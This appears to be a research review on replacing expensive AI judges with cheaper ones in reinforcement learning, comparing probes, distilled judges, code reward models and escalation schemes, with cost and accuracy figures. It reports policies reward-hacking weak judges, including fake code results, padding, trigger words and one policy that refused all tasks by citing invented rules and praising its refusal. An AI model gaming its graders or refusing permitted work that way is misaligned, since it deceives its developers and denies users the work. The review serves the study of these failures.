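The filter discarded about 15% of the sessions, those on which strong judges disagreed. This makes sense for training, since a majority vote on such a session is often wrong. But the small judge then learns only from cases that were clear to the strong judges, while OSReward's hard set consists mostly of disputed ones. Still, the filter can't explain much of the small judge's trouble with hard cases. OS-Shepherd-9B loses 26 points between the full set and the hard set, and Opus loses 20 even though Sun and colleagues didn't train it on the filtered sessions.

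A more serious problem is that good judges tend to err on the same sessions, and the filter keeps the mistakes they share. If they all accept a failure, it enters the training data as a success, and the small judge learns to accept similar failures. A trick that works on the expensive judges will then probably work on the distilled one too.

On 99% of OSReward's sessions, at least one of the judges that Sun and colleagues pooled was right, so they are rarely all wrong at once. A filter that uses only a few strong judges and tolerates a little disagreement will let more mistakes through.

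Human labels could fill the gap, but they are slow to produce. OSReward's annotators and reviewers spent roughly 800 hours on about 1,100 sessions, or about 40 minutes per session. At that rate, labeling the roughly 12,000 discarded sessions would take almost 9,000 hours. Labeling 300 of them would take about 200 hours and give the developer a test set drawn from the cases that the small judge never saw in training.

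### Reading a verdict from a model's activations

A probe needs far fewer labels because the language model underneath it isn't trained. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds one on Qwen3-1.7B to grade answers to science questions. Qwen3-1.7B is a poor judge when it writes its verdicts. In 33.7% of 4,518 test decisions, it marked a criterion as met when GPT-4o, which supplied the reference labels, had marked it as unmet.

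For the probe, the model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, but it doesn't write anything. Xie and colleagues take its activations at the last token, from one of the middle or later layers, as a list of numbers $h$. A linear classifier turns them into a probability that the answer meets the criterion:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ to make $p$ match GPT-4o's verdicts as closely as possible. The reward for an answer is the average of the probabilities for all its criteria, weighted by each criterion's importance in the rubric.

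The probe that later served as a reward needed 500 answers labeled with 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o and cost about $2.43. The accuracy figures come from a second probe, which used 2,400 answers and cost $11.62. It wrongly marked criteria as met in 6.7% of decisions and as unmet in 9.0%. One test answer said only that stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, but the criterion also required an explanation of how fusion releases energy. The written verdict marked the criterion as met, while the probe marked it as unmet.

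The second probe reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria) of 0.835. The same model's written verdicts scored 0.443, and those of an 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.609. Training the probe on 250 questions instead of 1,000 lowered its score only to 0.818, so the $2.43 probe is probably not much less accurate than the second.

These results depend on where the answers come from. Xie and colleagues trained the probe on two answers per question, one from the original dataset and one from the model Qwen3-4B. When they added answers from two other models to the test set, macro-F1 fell to 0.741. Half of the answers in the enlarged set were still of the original kinds, so the probe probably scored below 0.741 on the new ones. This matters because a policy's answers also change as it trains.

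All of the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than correctness. On a related dataset, a human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criteria, weighted by importance. If GPT-4o makes consistent mistakes, the probe will learn them.

### Judging code without running tests

For code, the grader to replace is often a test suite. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that only 28% of the code changes suitable for training in popular Python projects came with tests. Tests can also be slow. On a standard benchmark, they took about 50 seconds per patch (a proposed code change). The researchers trained R4P, a 32-billion-parameter judge that predicts whether a patch fixes the reported problem. It takes less than a second per patch but needs two large GPUs.

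R4P reads a problem description and four candidate patches, reasons in writing, and lists the patches it judges correct. It learned this through GRPO, with a reward equal to the share of the four patches it classified correctly. The training patches came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their labels came from tests.

Grading patches in groups helps because the model can compare them. If one patch handles a missing value and another doesn't, the difference reveals a bug that is easy to overlook when reading either patch alone. When models grade patches one at a time, they accept many more bad ones.

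On 1,340 patches from other agents, about half of them correct, R4P was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 71.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. R4P's base model scored 61.9% when it judged patches in groups and 55.9% when it judged them one at a time, where guessing would get about 50%. R4P classified all four patches correctly in 41.8% of groups. If its errors were spread evenly, this would happen in only 27% of groups, so the errors must be concentrated on certain problems. In a GRPO run, some groups would therefore get mostly correct grades and others would get grades of little use.

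A second design reads everything the agent did instead of only the final patch. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to answer YES or NO to whether a coding session solved its problem, again with tests as the source of labels. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

Researchers usually test such a judge by having it pick the best of several sessions on the same problem. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that did almost equally well on this test, raising the share of problems solved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when they compared successful sessions with failed ones across the whole benchmark, the first version gave the successful session a higher score 76% of the time and the second 67%. The second version's estimates of the chance of success were also off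 by 21 points on average, against 8 for the first. Only the first version worked as a reward in training.

This judge needed much more data than the probe. With 500 training examples, its scores were off by 48 points on average, and with 100,000 they were off by 7. This may be partly because Shum and colleagues trained a whole language model rather than one small classifier, and because coding sessions are longer and more varied than answers to science questions.

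The training data for both code judges labels a patch as correct if it passes the tests. If the tests are incomplete, an incorrect patch can pass and be labeled correct, and the judge may learn to accept similar patches.

### Judges written as programs

Programs are the cheapest judges to run. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs for about $7 in total. Each program scores an answer on one quality, such as relevance, readability or specific evidence. To compare two answers, each program scores both and votes for the higher-scoring one, or abstains if the scores are close. The researchers used up to 500 labeled pairs to set each program's threshold for abstaining and to choose the best 8 to 21 programs. A statistical model then weights the votes by each program's estimated reliability, based on how often the programs agree.

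The programs picked the better answer 78.1% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 79.7% for an open model with 13 billion parameters and about 88% for the best judges. The programs compared 439 pairs of answers per second on an ordinary processor, while the 13-billion-parameter model compared 9 per second on a GPU.

Grading rollouts would be harder than this test, because Huang and colleagues left out maths, code and pairs of similar quality, and rollouts from one policy on one task are often close in quality. The programs also can't check whether an answer is true. They measure features such as word overlap with the question, sentence length, and how many names and numbers the answer contains. A policy could learn to produce all of these without giving better answers.

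The developer can at least read the code and see which features earn reward. When Huang and colleagues added decorative formatting to one of two equally good answers, the programs' verdict changed in 23.1% of cases. A coding agent then removed the bonuses for lists and headings, and the figure fell to 13.7%. The same edits helped less against made-up citations, which changed 20.3% of verdicts before the edits and 17.3% after.

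### What to check before choosing a judge

Overall agreement with an expensive judge is a poor way to choose among these options, because most rollouts in a random sample are easy to grade and the expensive judge may make the same mistakes as the cheap one. A better test is to have each candidate judge grade a few hundred failures that look like successes, taken from the policy it will grade. Rollouts on which strong judges disagree are a good place to find them. People, or a reference judge that can open files and run code, should decide the correct labels.

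The main figure to compare is the share of these failures that each judge accepts. With 200 failures, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is precise enough to distinguish Gemini 3 Flash from Opus but not the two sizes of OS-Shepherd from each other.

The developer also needs to know how many real successes each judge accepts, since a judge could avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything. Probes and yes-or-no models like SWE-RM give a probability, so the developer can adjust the threshold for acceptance. To compare two such judges, the developer can set both thresholds to accept the same share of real successes and see which judge accepts fewer failures. A judge that writes only "pass" or "fail" has no threshold to adjust, though a different prompt may make it stricter.

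Another check is to have the judge pick the best of 2, 4, 8 and up to 32 rollouts for each task, and measure how often its pick actually succeeded. With a sound judge, this share should rise with the number of rollouts. When Shum and colleagues trained their judge on fewer than 5,000 examples, the share sometimes fell instead, because a larger group is more likely to contain a failed rollout with a mistakenly high score. Training also favors rollouts with high scores, and it samples far more than 32, so a judge that fails this check is unlikely to be a reliable reward.

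## What happens when a policy is trained against a cheaper judge

The checks described so far use rollouts that already exist. During training, the policy produces new ones and learns from whatever the judge gets wrong, so the only full test of a judge is to train against it. Several groups have done this with different judges, keeping the policy, tasks and other settings the same.

### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

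The most detailed comparison comes from the company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to answer medical questions and, in separate runs, science questions. Each question had its own rubric. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. They describe GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as substantially more expensive to run.

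A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose steeply, while the panel's score for the same answers rose much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

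The trend in this share is easier to interpret than its level. The policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so an inaccurate judge will newly credit some criteria by mistake even if the policy has learned nothing. The share can also rise because real improvements become rarer, even if mistakes do not become more common. But with GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, so a growing part of the reward came from the judge's mistakes.

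Over training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained policy's answers, it wrongly credited only two to four times as many (10.3% of medical criteria against 4.8%, and 19.8% of science criteria against 5.5%). This suggests that training widened the difference between the judges, although the first comparison, unlike the second, counts only new credits that the whole panel rejected.

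The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or mentioned something related to what the criterion required. The stronger judge made fewer of these mistakes but still made some of each kind.

The medical benchmark HealthBench gave an outside check on quality. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. These figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so even the policy trained with the weak judge improved overall, by a little over half as much as the one trained with the strong judge. Stopping the weak judge's run at step 200 would have given nearly three quarters of the strong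 judge's improvement. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it can miss damage to qualities that rubrics leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues found such damage even under the strong judge.

The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these larger policies higher scores. But as in the earlier run, the share of new credits that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the larger policies exploited the judge at about the same rate.

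Each setup had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the contrast between the judges, although the pattern appeared in both subjects. The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with a macro-F1 of about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the new credits that the panel rejected under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have been correct.

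### Counting accepted errors against known answers

A task with known answers removes the doubt about the panel. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The reward came from the probability the judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. A program with the correct answers counted the judge's mistakes but did not affect the reward.

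The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. To make the judges comparable, Wang set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the correct solutions before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 (%) | Test accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45 | 99 | 9 |
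| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 | 86 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 47 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43 | 99 | 2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27 | 89 | 21 |

The policy learned to exploit every judge. Within each family of models, it exploited the larger judge less, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely, accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers by the end of training. With the least accurate judges, the policy lost most of its ability to solve the problems.

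Wang also ran the same training with the true answers as the reward. With this reward, the small policy's accuracy was 32% at step 150, so it had little to gain from a run this short, and the judges caused the large falls in the table. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained about 5 points from the true answers, but with the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, it ended where it had started, at 61%. Many of the wrong solutions that judge accepted were fluent and nearly right, and one was wrong only in the final addition.

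Wang used combinations of policy and judge chosen in advance to test whether a policy fools its judge mainly when it is almost as capable as the judge. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger advantage over the small policy, in both size and skill at the task, than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, yet the small policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations were too few to separate statistically the effect of the judge's own capability from that of its advantage over the policy, but the result does not support a rule that the judge need only be several times larger than the policy.

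### Judges that reason before they score

All of these judges were general-purpose models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale trained models specifically to judge, much as Sun and colleagues did for computer use, and then trained policies against them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they had GPT-OSS-120B score answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

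GPT-OSS-120B was the reference judge throughout. Some of the small judges learned to give an immediate score. Others first learned to copy GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to come close to its score. Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

When the judge gave its score immediately, every policy ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the training judge's top score while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger judge delayed the fall and let the GPT-OSS-120B score peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Penalizing drift from the starting model didn't help at any of the four strengths tested, and neither did giving the judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B.

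When policies were trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing the tasks. In the 100 outputs that the researchers inspected, it consistently refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B still rewarded these answers after the researchers tried several times to rewrite its instructions so that it would detect them.

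The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where it compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It chose the policy's answers about 90% of the time in creative writing, which ranked this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5, and 39% of the time on difficult technical requests. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers used similar tricks and scored 91% and 86%. The policies trained from the other two starting models did not score as high on the benchmark, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

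The reasoning judges used a lot of compute. The 8-billion-parameter one wrote about 1,000 tokens per grade, and the researchers ran the reasoning judges on 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the policy. The extra compute mainly made the judges imitate GPT-OSS-120B more closely. Policies trained with the cheaper judges exploited mistakes that GPT-OSS-120B does not make, while the policy trained with the reasoning judges eventually found a mistake that it does make. The policy would probably have found the same trick if the researchers had trained it against GPT-OSS-120B itself, though they did not run that experiment.

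The judges' prior agreement with GPT-OSS-120B did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9, yet only the first led to ordinary reward hacking. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained only on GPT-OSS-120B's scores, not its reasoning, reached 86.0. Policies trained against it also came to score poorly with GPT-OSS-120B while scoring well with their own judge. Copying the reasoning apparently made the 4-billion-parameter judge grade more like GPT-OSS-120B in ways the agreement score could not measure.

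### A small probe that trained a better policy than a larger judge

In another experiment, the much cheaper judge produced the better policy. Xie and colleagues used their probe on Qwen3-1.7B, which reads verdicts from the model's activations, as the reward for a policy that answers science questions. For comparison, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with written verdicts from Qwen3-8B, and with probes on three other sizes of Qwen3. GPT-4o scored each trained policy on 100 held-out questions. The table compares those scores with each judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers.

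| Training judge | Judge's macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe took 2.3 hours of judging time, and the written verdicts took 10.7 times as long, at 25 hours. The whole run with the probe was only 21% shorter, at 8.9 hours instead of 11.2, because the policy still had to generate rollouts and learn from them.

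The test favored the probe, because GPT-4o had labeled its training data and also scored the final policies. A policy trained with the probe therefore learned GPT-4o's preferences. The judge that wrote verdicts wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels. Xie and colleagues made two checks that didn't depend on GPT-4o's scores. A human reader preferred the probe-trained policy's answers on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained policy's on 6. Training with the probe also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, from 33.5% to 38.8%. These checks support the improvement over the untrained policy, but neither included the policy trained on written verdicts.

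The difference between 0.643 and 0.594 is also small for a test of 100 questions. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662, and there was one training run per judge. A safer conclusion is that the probe did about as well as the larger judge in a tenth of the judging time. That doesn't contradict the results with weak judges, since the probe was more accurate than the larger judge on fixed answers.

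The larger probes' results are harder to explain. The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. In a sample of 32 rollouts from late in training, it gave an average reward of 1.000, although GPT-4o later scored that policy at only 0.506. The 1.7B probe gave an average of 0.911, and the written verdicts averaged 0.706. The sample is tiny and comes from different questions than the final test, but it looks as though the policy had learned to get full reward from the 8B probe without answering well.

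Xie and colleagues point out that such uniform rewards leave GRPO little to learn from. Within a group, the 8B probe's rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.0005. Standard GRPO makes this worse by dividing by that standard deviation. A difference of 0.0005 can produce advantages as large as a difference of 0.1 would, so training reinforces differences that are probably meaningless.

A developer can look for this during a run. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses two measures: the share of response pairs in a group with identical rewards, and the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. A probe almost never gives exactly equal rewards, so the developer would need to count rewards as tied when they differ by less than a small threshold.

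### Why the error rate doesn't determine the damage

How much harm a grader's mistakes do depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding mistakes to a verifier that otherwise graded long sums correctly. Without these mistakes, their two models went from answering about 20% of sums correctly to about 90% over 500 training steps.

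Random mistakes, which affect every answer with the same probability, slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Consistent false rejections had a similar effect. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language-identification program. Both then improved at the math problems. Egashira and colleagues class this as a delay, but an overly strict judge can also cause side effects that a developer is unlikely to want, such as this change of language. If the judge rejects every answer on some topic, the policy learns nothing about that topic.

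Consistent false acceptances did lasting damage. A verifier that accepted any answer close to the correct one was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. The policy then received the same reward whatever it did, so it stopped improving. Other verifiers accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was a polite opening, the models added it, mostly kept reasoning correctly, and stalled below the level they reached with correct grades. When it was the name of a programming language, the models began to write imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

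To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how a pattern relates to good work before training begins. If $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain pattern $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that rollout $y$ would have with correct grades, the *conditional advantage* of the pattern is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means rollouts with the pattern tend to be better than others in their group. When the policy already produced a pattern often, a negative value led to collapse and a positive one usually to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value died out before doing any harm, but those with a positive value could still spread because ordinary training reinforced them along with the good work. This fits Wang and colleagues' experiments with bonuses for particular features, in which exploitation began sooner when the feature already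 tended to appear in good answers.

The number of mistakes a verifier made at the start was a poor predictor of the damage it did in training. In one test, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. In another, it accepted errors in only one of those directions, so it made fewer mistakes at first. The second verifier did more damage, probably because it pushed the model's answers steadily in one direction.

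These mistakes were planted, with one simple trigger each, on a single arithmetic task. A real judge has many overlapping weaknesses, so its average accuracy may be more informative. In Wang's maths experiments, the policy generally fooled judges less by the end of training if they had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before it. The rank correlation was −0.69, but with only 12 combinations the confidence interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

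A developer can estimate conditional advantage without training anything by having the expensive judge grade a few hundred rollouts from the current policy, then examining the ones that the cheap judge wrongly accepts. If many of them share a feature that the policy produces often and that is associated with worse work, the cheap judge is dangerous even if its overall error rate is low.

### Size and price as guides to accuracy

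GPT-4o-mini did badly in Scale AI's experiment, but its price doesn't explain why. Before choosing the two training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates' judgments with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy.

| Judge | Medical: agreement (%) | Medical: wrongly accepted (%) | Science: agreement (%) | Science: wrongly accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
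| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 7.7 | 90.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 7.7 | 84.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

GPT-OSS-20B is a sixth the size of GPT-OSS-120B, but it agrees with the panel almost as often and wrongly accepts only slightly more criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than GPT-OSS-20B but wrongly accepts five to seven times as many, so a developer who chose the larger of these two would get the worse judge. At the top of the table, GPT-5 is barely better than GPT-OSS-120B.

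These figures suggest that GPT-OSS-20B could replace the larger model with little loss of quality, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy against it. They measured its agreement on answers that had not yet been optimized to score well with it, and the reasoning-judge study found that training against judges with nearly equal agreement can produce very different policies. The table is good evidence for ruling out Qwen3-30B-A3B, but weaker evidence for trusting GPT-OSS-20B.

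Two other comparisons of training judges also found that a larger model isn't always worth paying for. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes training one policy separately with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model, using the same questions and rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the resulting policies as comparable in quality. The paper argues that a judge in rubric-based training needs to apply a given rubric reliably, which demands less than general capability. Because Sonnet did all the final scoring, the comparison would miss any trick that fools both Sonnet and the training judge.

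In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with each of five judges. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.257 to 0.296 with the worst judge and 0.339 with the best. The gap between the best and worst judges (0.043) was about as large as the gain from training with the worst (0.039).

In a second test, on 1,000 of the questions, the researchers cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Scale AI's experiment, now scored lowest, at 0.208, compared with 0.266 for the untrained policy. It had learned to write such long answers that 97% of them reached the limit.

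This judge may have behaved differently because the researchers used it differently. Scale AI had it mark each criterion separately, while Liu, Harrington and colleagues asked it for a single rating of the whole answer, with minimal reasoning. A single rating probably leaves more room for a general preference for long answers. In the same test, a length penalty raised the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini from 0.296 to 0.314 at no extra cost, close to the 0.317 reached with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 and no penalty.

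### The comparisons still missing

None of these experiments varies the judge's price over a wide range while holding the amount of training fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues trained against two judges. Wang used eight, but all were small models grading policies of similar or smaller size on school maths. A proper sweep would train one policy for the same number of steps against perhaps six judges, from very cheap to very expensive, with several runs for each, and use known answers or human labels to count the errors each judge accepted. It would show whether these errors fall steadily as spending rises or stop falling at some price.

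The sweep would also need to include the expensive reference judge as a training judge. Scale AI never trained a policy against its panel, and the Meta and Yale team never trained one against GPT-OSS-120B, so neither study can show which accepted errors would have survived training with the expensive judge. None of these experiments involves long agent sessions, where judging costs the most and a cheap judge saves the most money.

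A second sweep would hold total spending fixed instead of the number of steps. A comparison at equal steps leaves out the extra rollouts that the savings from a cheaper judge could buy. More training doesn't always help, however. In Scale AI's medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score was falling after step 200, so spending the savings on more steps would probably have made the policy worse.

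## Escalating doubtful cases and retraining the cheap judge

A developer who saves money by using a cheap judge can spend some of it on verdicts from the expensive judge instead of on more training. There are two ways to use those verdicts. In *escalation*, the cheap judge grades every rollout but passes those it grades with low confidence to the expensive judge, whose verdict replaces the cheap judge's. In *retraining*, the developer occasionally pauses the run, has the expensive judge grade a sample of current rollouts, and trains the cheap judge on the results before resuming.

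The cost of escalation depends mainly on how many of the cheap judge's verdicts are uncertain. In OSReward's example, grading the whole run costs $68 with the 9-billion-parameter judge and about $4,320 with Opus. Escalating 20% of the sessions to Opus would bring the total to about $930, and escalating 60% would bring it to about $2,660.

### How a reward model can tell that it is unsure

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of escalation during training. Its cheap judge is a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on 6,766 pairs of responses. It reads a task and two responses and outputs a number that is positive if the first response is better and further from zero the larger the difference. The expensive judge is DeepSeek-R1.

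They chose a model that compares pairs because an ordinary reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every score for one task doesn't change how the model ranks the responses. Two equally good reward models can therefore give the same response very different scores, so disagreement between their scores is a poor sign that either is wrong. Comparing two responses to the same task avoids this problem because the added constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

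A reward model can be unsure because two responses are about equally good, or because they are unlike anything in its training data. An expensive judge can't help much in the first case, so Xu and colleagues escalate only in the second. They turn the model's internal activations for a pair into a list of features $\phi$, using a fixed random transformation. After training, they run through the training data once more to compute a matrix $\Sigma$, which is small in directions that the training pairs cover well and large elsewhere. The uncertainty is

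$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. A familiar pair has a $u$ close to 1, and an unfamiliar one has a higher value. Computing it takes a single pass through the reward model, with no extra samples.

### How the expensive verdict changes the advantage

In training, the policy produces four rollouts per task, which make six pairs. If a pair's uncertainty is below a threshold, the reward model's output becomes the difference $d_{ij}$ between rollouts $i$ and $j$. If it is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two and answers that one is better or that they are tied. A tie counts as a difference of zero. A win counts as $\ln((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and a loss counts as the same number with a minus sign. The advantage of each rollout is its average difference from the others:

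$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

Here $K$ is the number of rollouts per task. This differs from GRPO mainly in that it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose the reward model prefers one rollout to each of the other three by 0.5, so that rollout's advantage is 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 then reviews one of the three pairs and prefers the other rollout. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that pair's difference becomes −4.6 and the first rollout's advantage falls to −1.2, because DeepSeek-R1's one verdict outweighs the reward model's other two. This is reasonable if DeepSeek-R1 is nearly always right, but a developer who escalates to a less reliable judge should choose a larger $\epsilon$.

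### Results against random escalation

Xu and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate was useful by also sending random pairs to DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, a test set of difficult comparisons, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. Escalating the most uncertain 44% of pairs raised accuracy to 81.9%, while escalating about as many random pairs raised it to 77.1%.

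However, the same number of calls took longer with uncertainty-based escalation, because DeepSeek-R1 spent more time on the uncertain pairs. The test took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 for random escalation. Interpolating between the published results suggests that random escalation would have reached about 78.5% in 3,007 seconds, which would reduce the advantage of uncertainty-based escalation from 4.8 points to about 3.4.

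The researchers then trained policies on about 20,000 tasks. All three benchmarks in the table use language models as judges.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 24.5 | 22.31 | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, most uncertain | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
| 18.3%, most uncertain | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
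| 6.4%, random | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

Uncertainty-based escalation did better in most comparisons, but the differences were small. Random escalation of 6.4% of pairs gave a lower Arena-Hard score than no escalation at all, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the better judge. This may be due to chance, or the large fixed differences may have made training less stable. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained with DeepSeek-R1 on every pair, so it can't show how much of the possible improvement escalation achieved.

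### When the uncertainty estimate is poor

A developer who can't modify the cheap judge can instead gauge its uncertainty by asking for the same grade several times, and escalate when the answers vary. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions with four responses each, where the judge had to give the best response the highest score. They measured costs relative to having GPT-5.4 grade each response once.

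Their low-budget version of escalation reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times that cost. Averaging eight grades from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for that type of question raised accuracy to 81.5%, the same accuracy as averaging eight grades from the full GPT-5.4 at 5 times the cost.

Escalation did worse because variation between grades was a weak sign of error. Ranking verdicts by this variation placed a randomly chosen error as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct verdict about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Repeated grades show how noisy a judge is, but they don't reveal its bias, because a biased judge can make the same mistake every time.

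A second problem was that escalating only some of the four responses rarely changed which one came first. In GRPO, partial escalation could even do harm. If the cheap judge gives four equally good rollouts a 7 each, and one of them then goes to an expensive judge that grades one point lower, that rollout gets a 6 and a negative advantage. A developer can avoid this by escalating whole groups, or pairs as Xu and colleagues do.

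Escalation works better when the judge's confidence is a more informative signal. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Jev costs 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for OpenAI's GPT-6. It was less confident in a wrong verdict than in a correct one 88% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 75% of the time on hard ones.

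With a threshold of 0.9, Jev passed 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right 92.5% of the time. The savings varied greatly with the task. Jev could judge all the ordinary comparisons itself and stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6's accuracy, but to do the same on a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, it had to escalate 90% of them.

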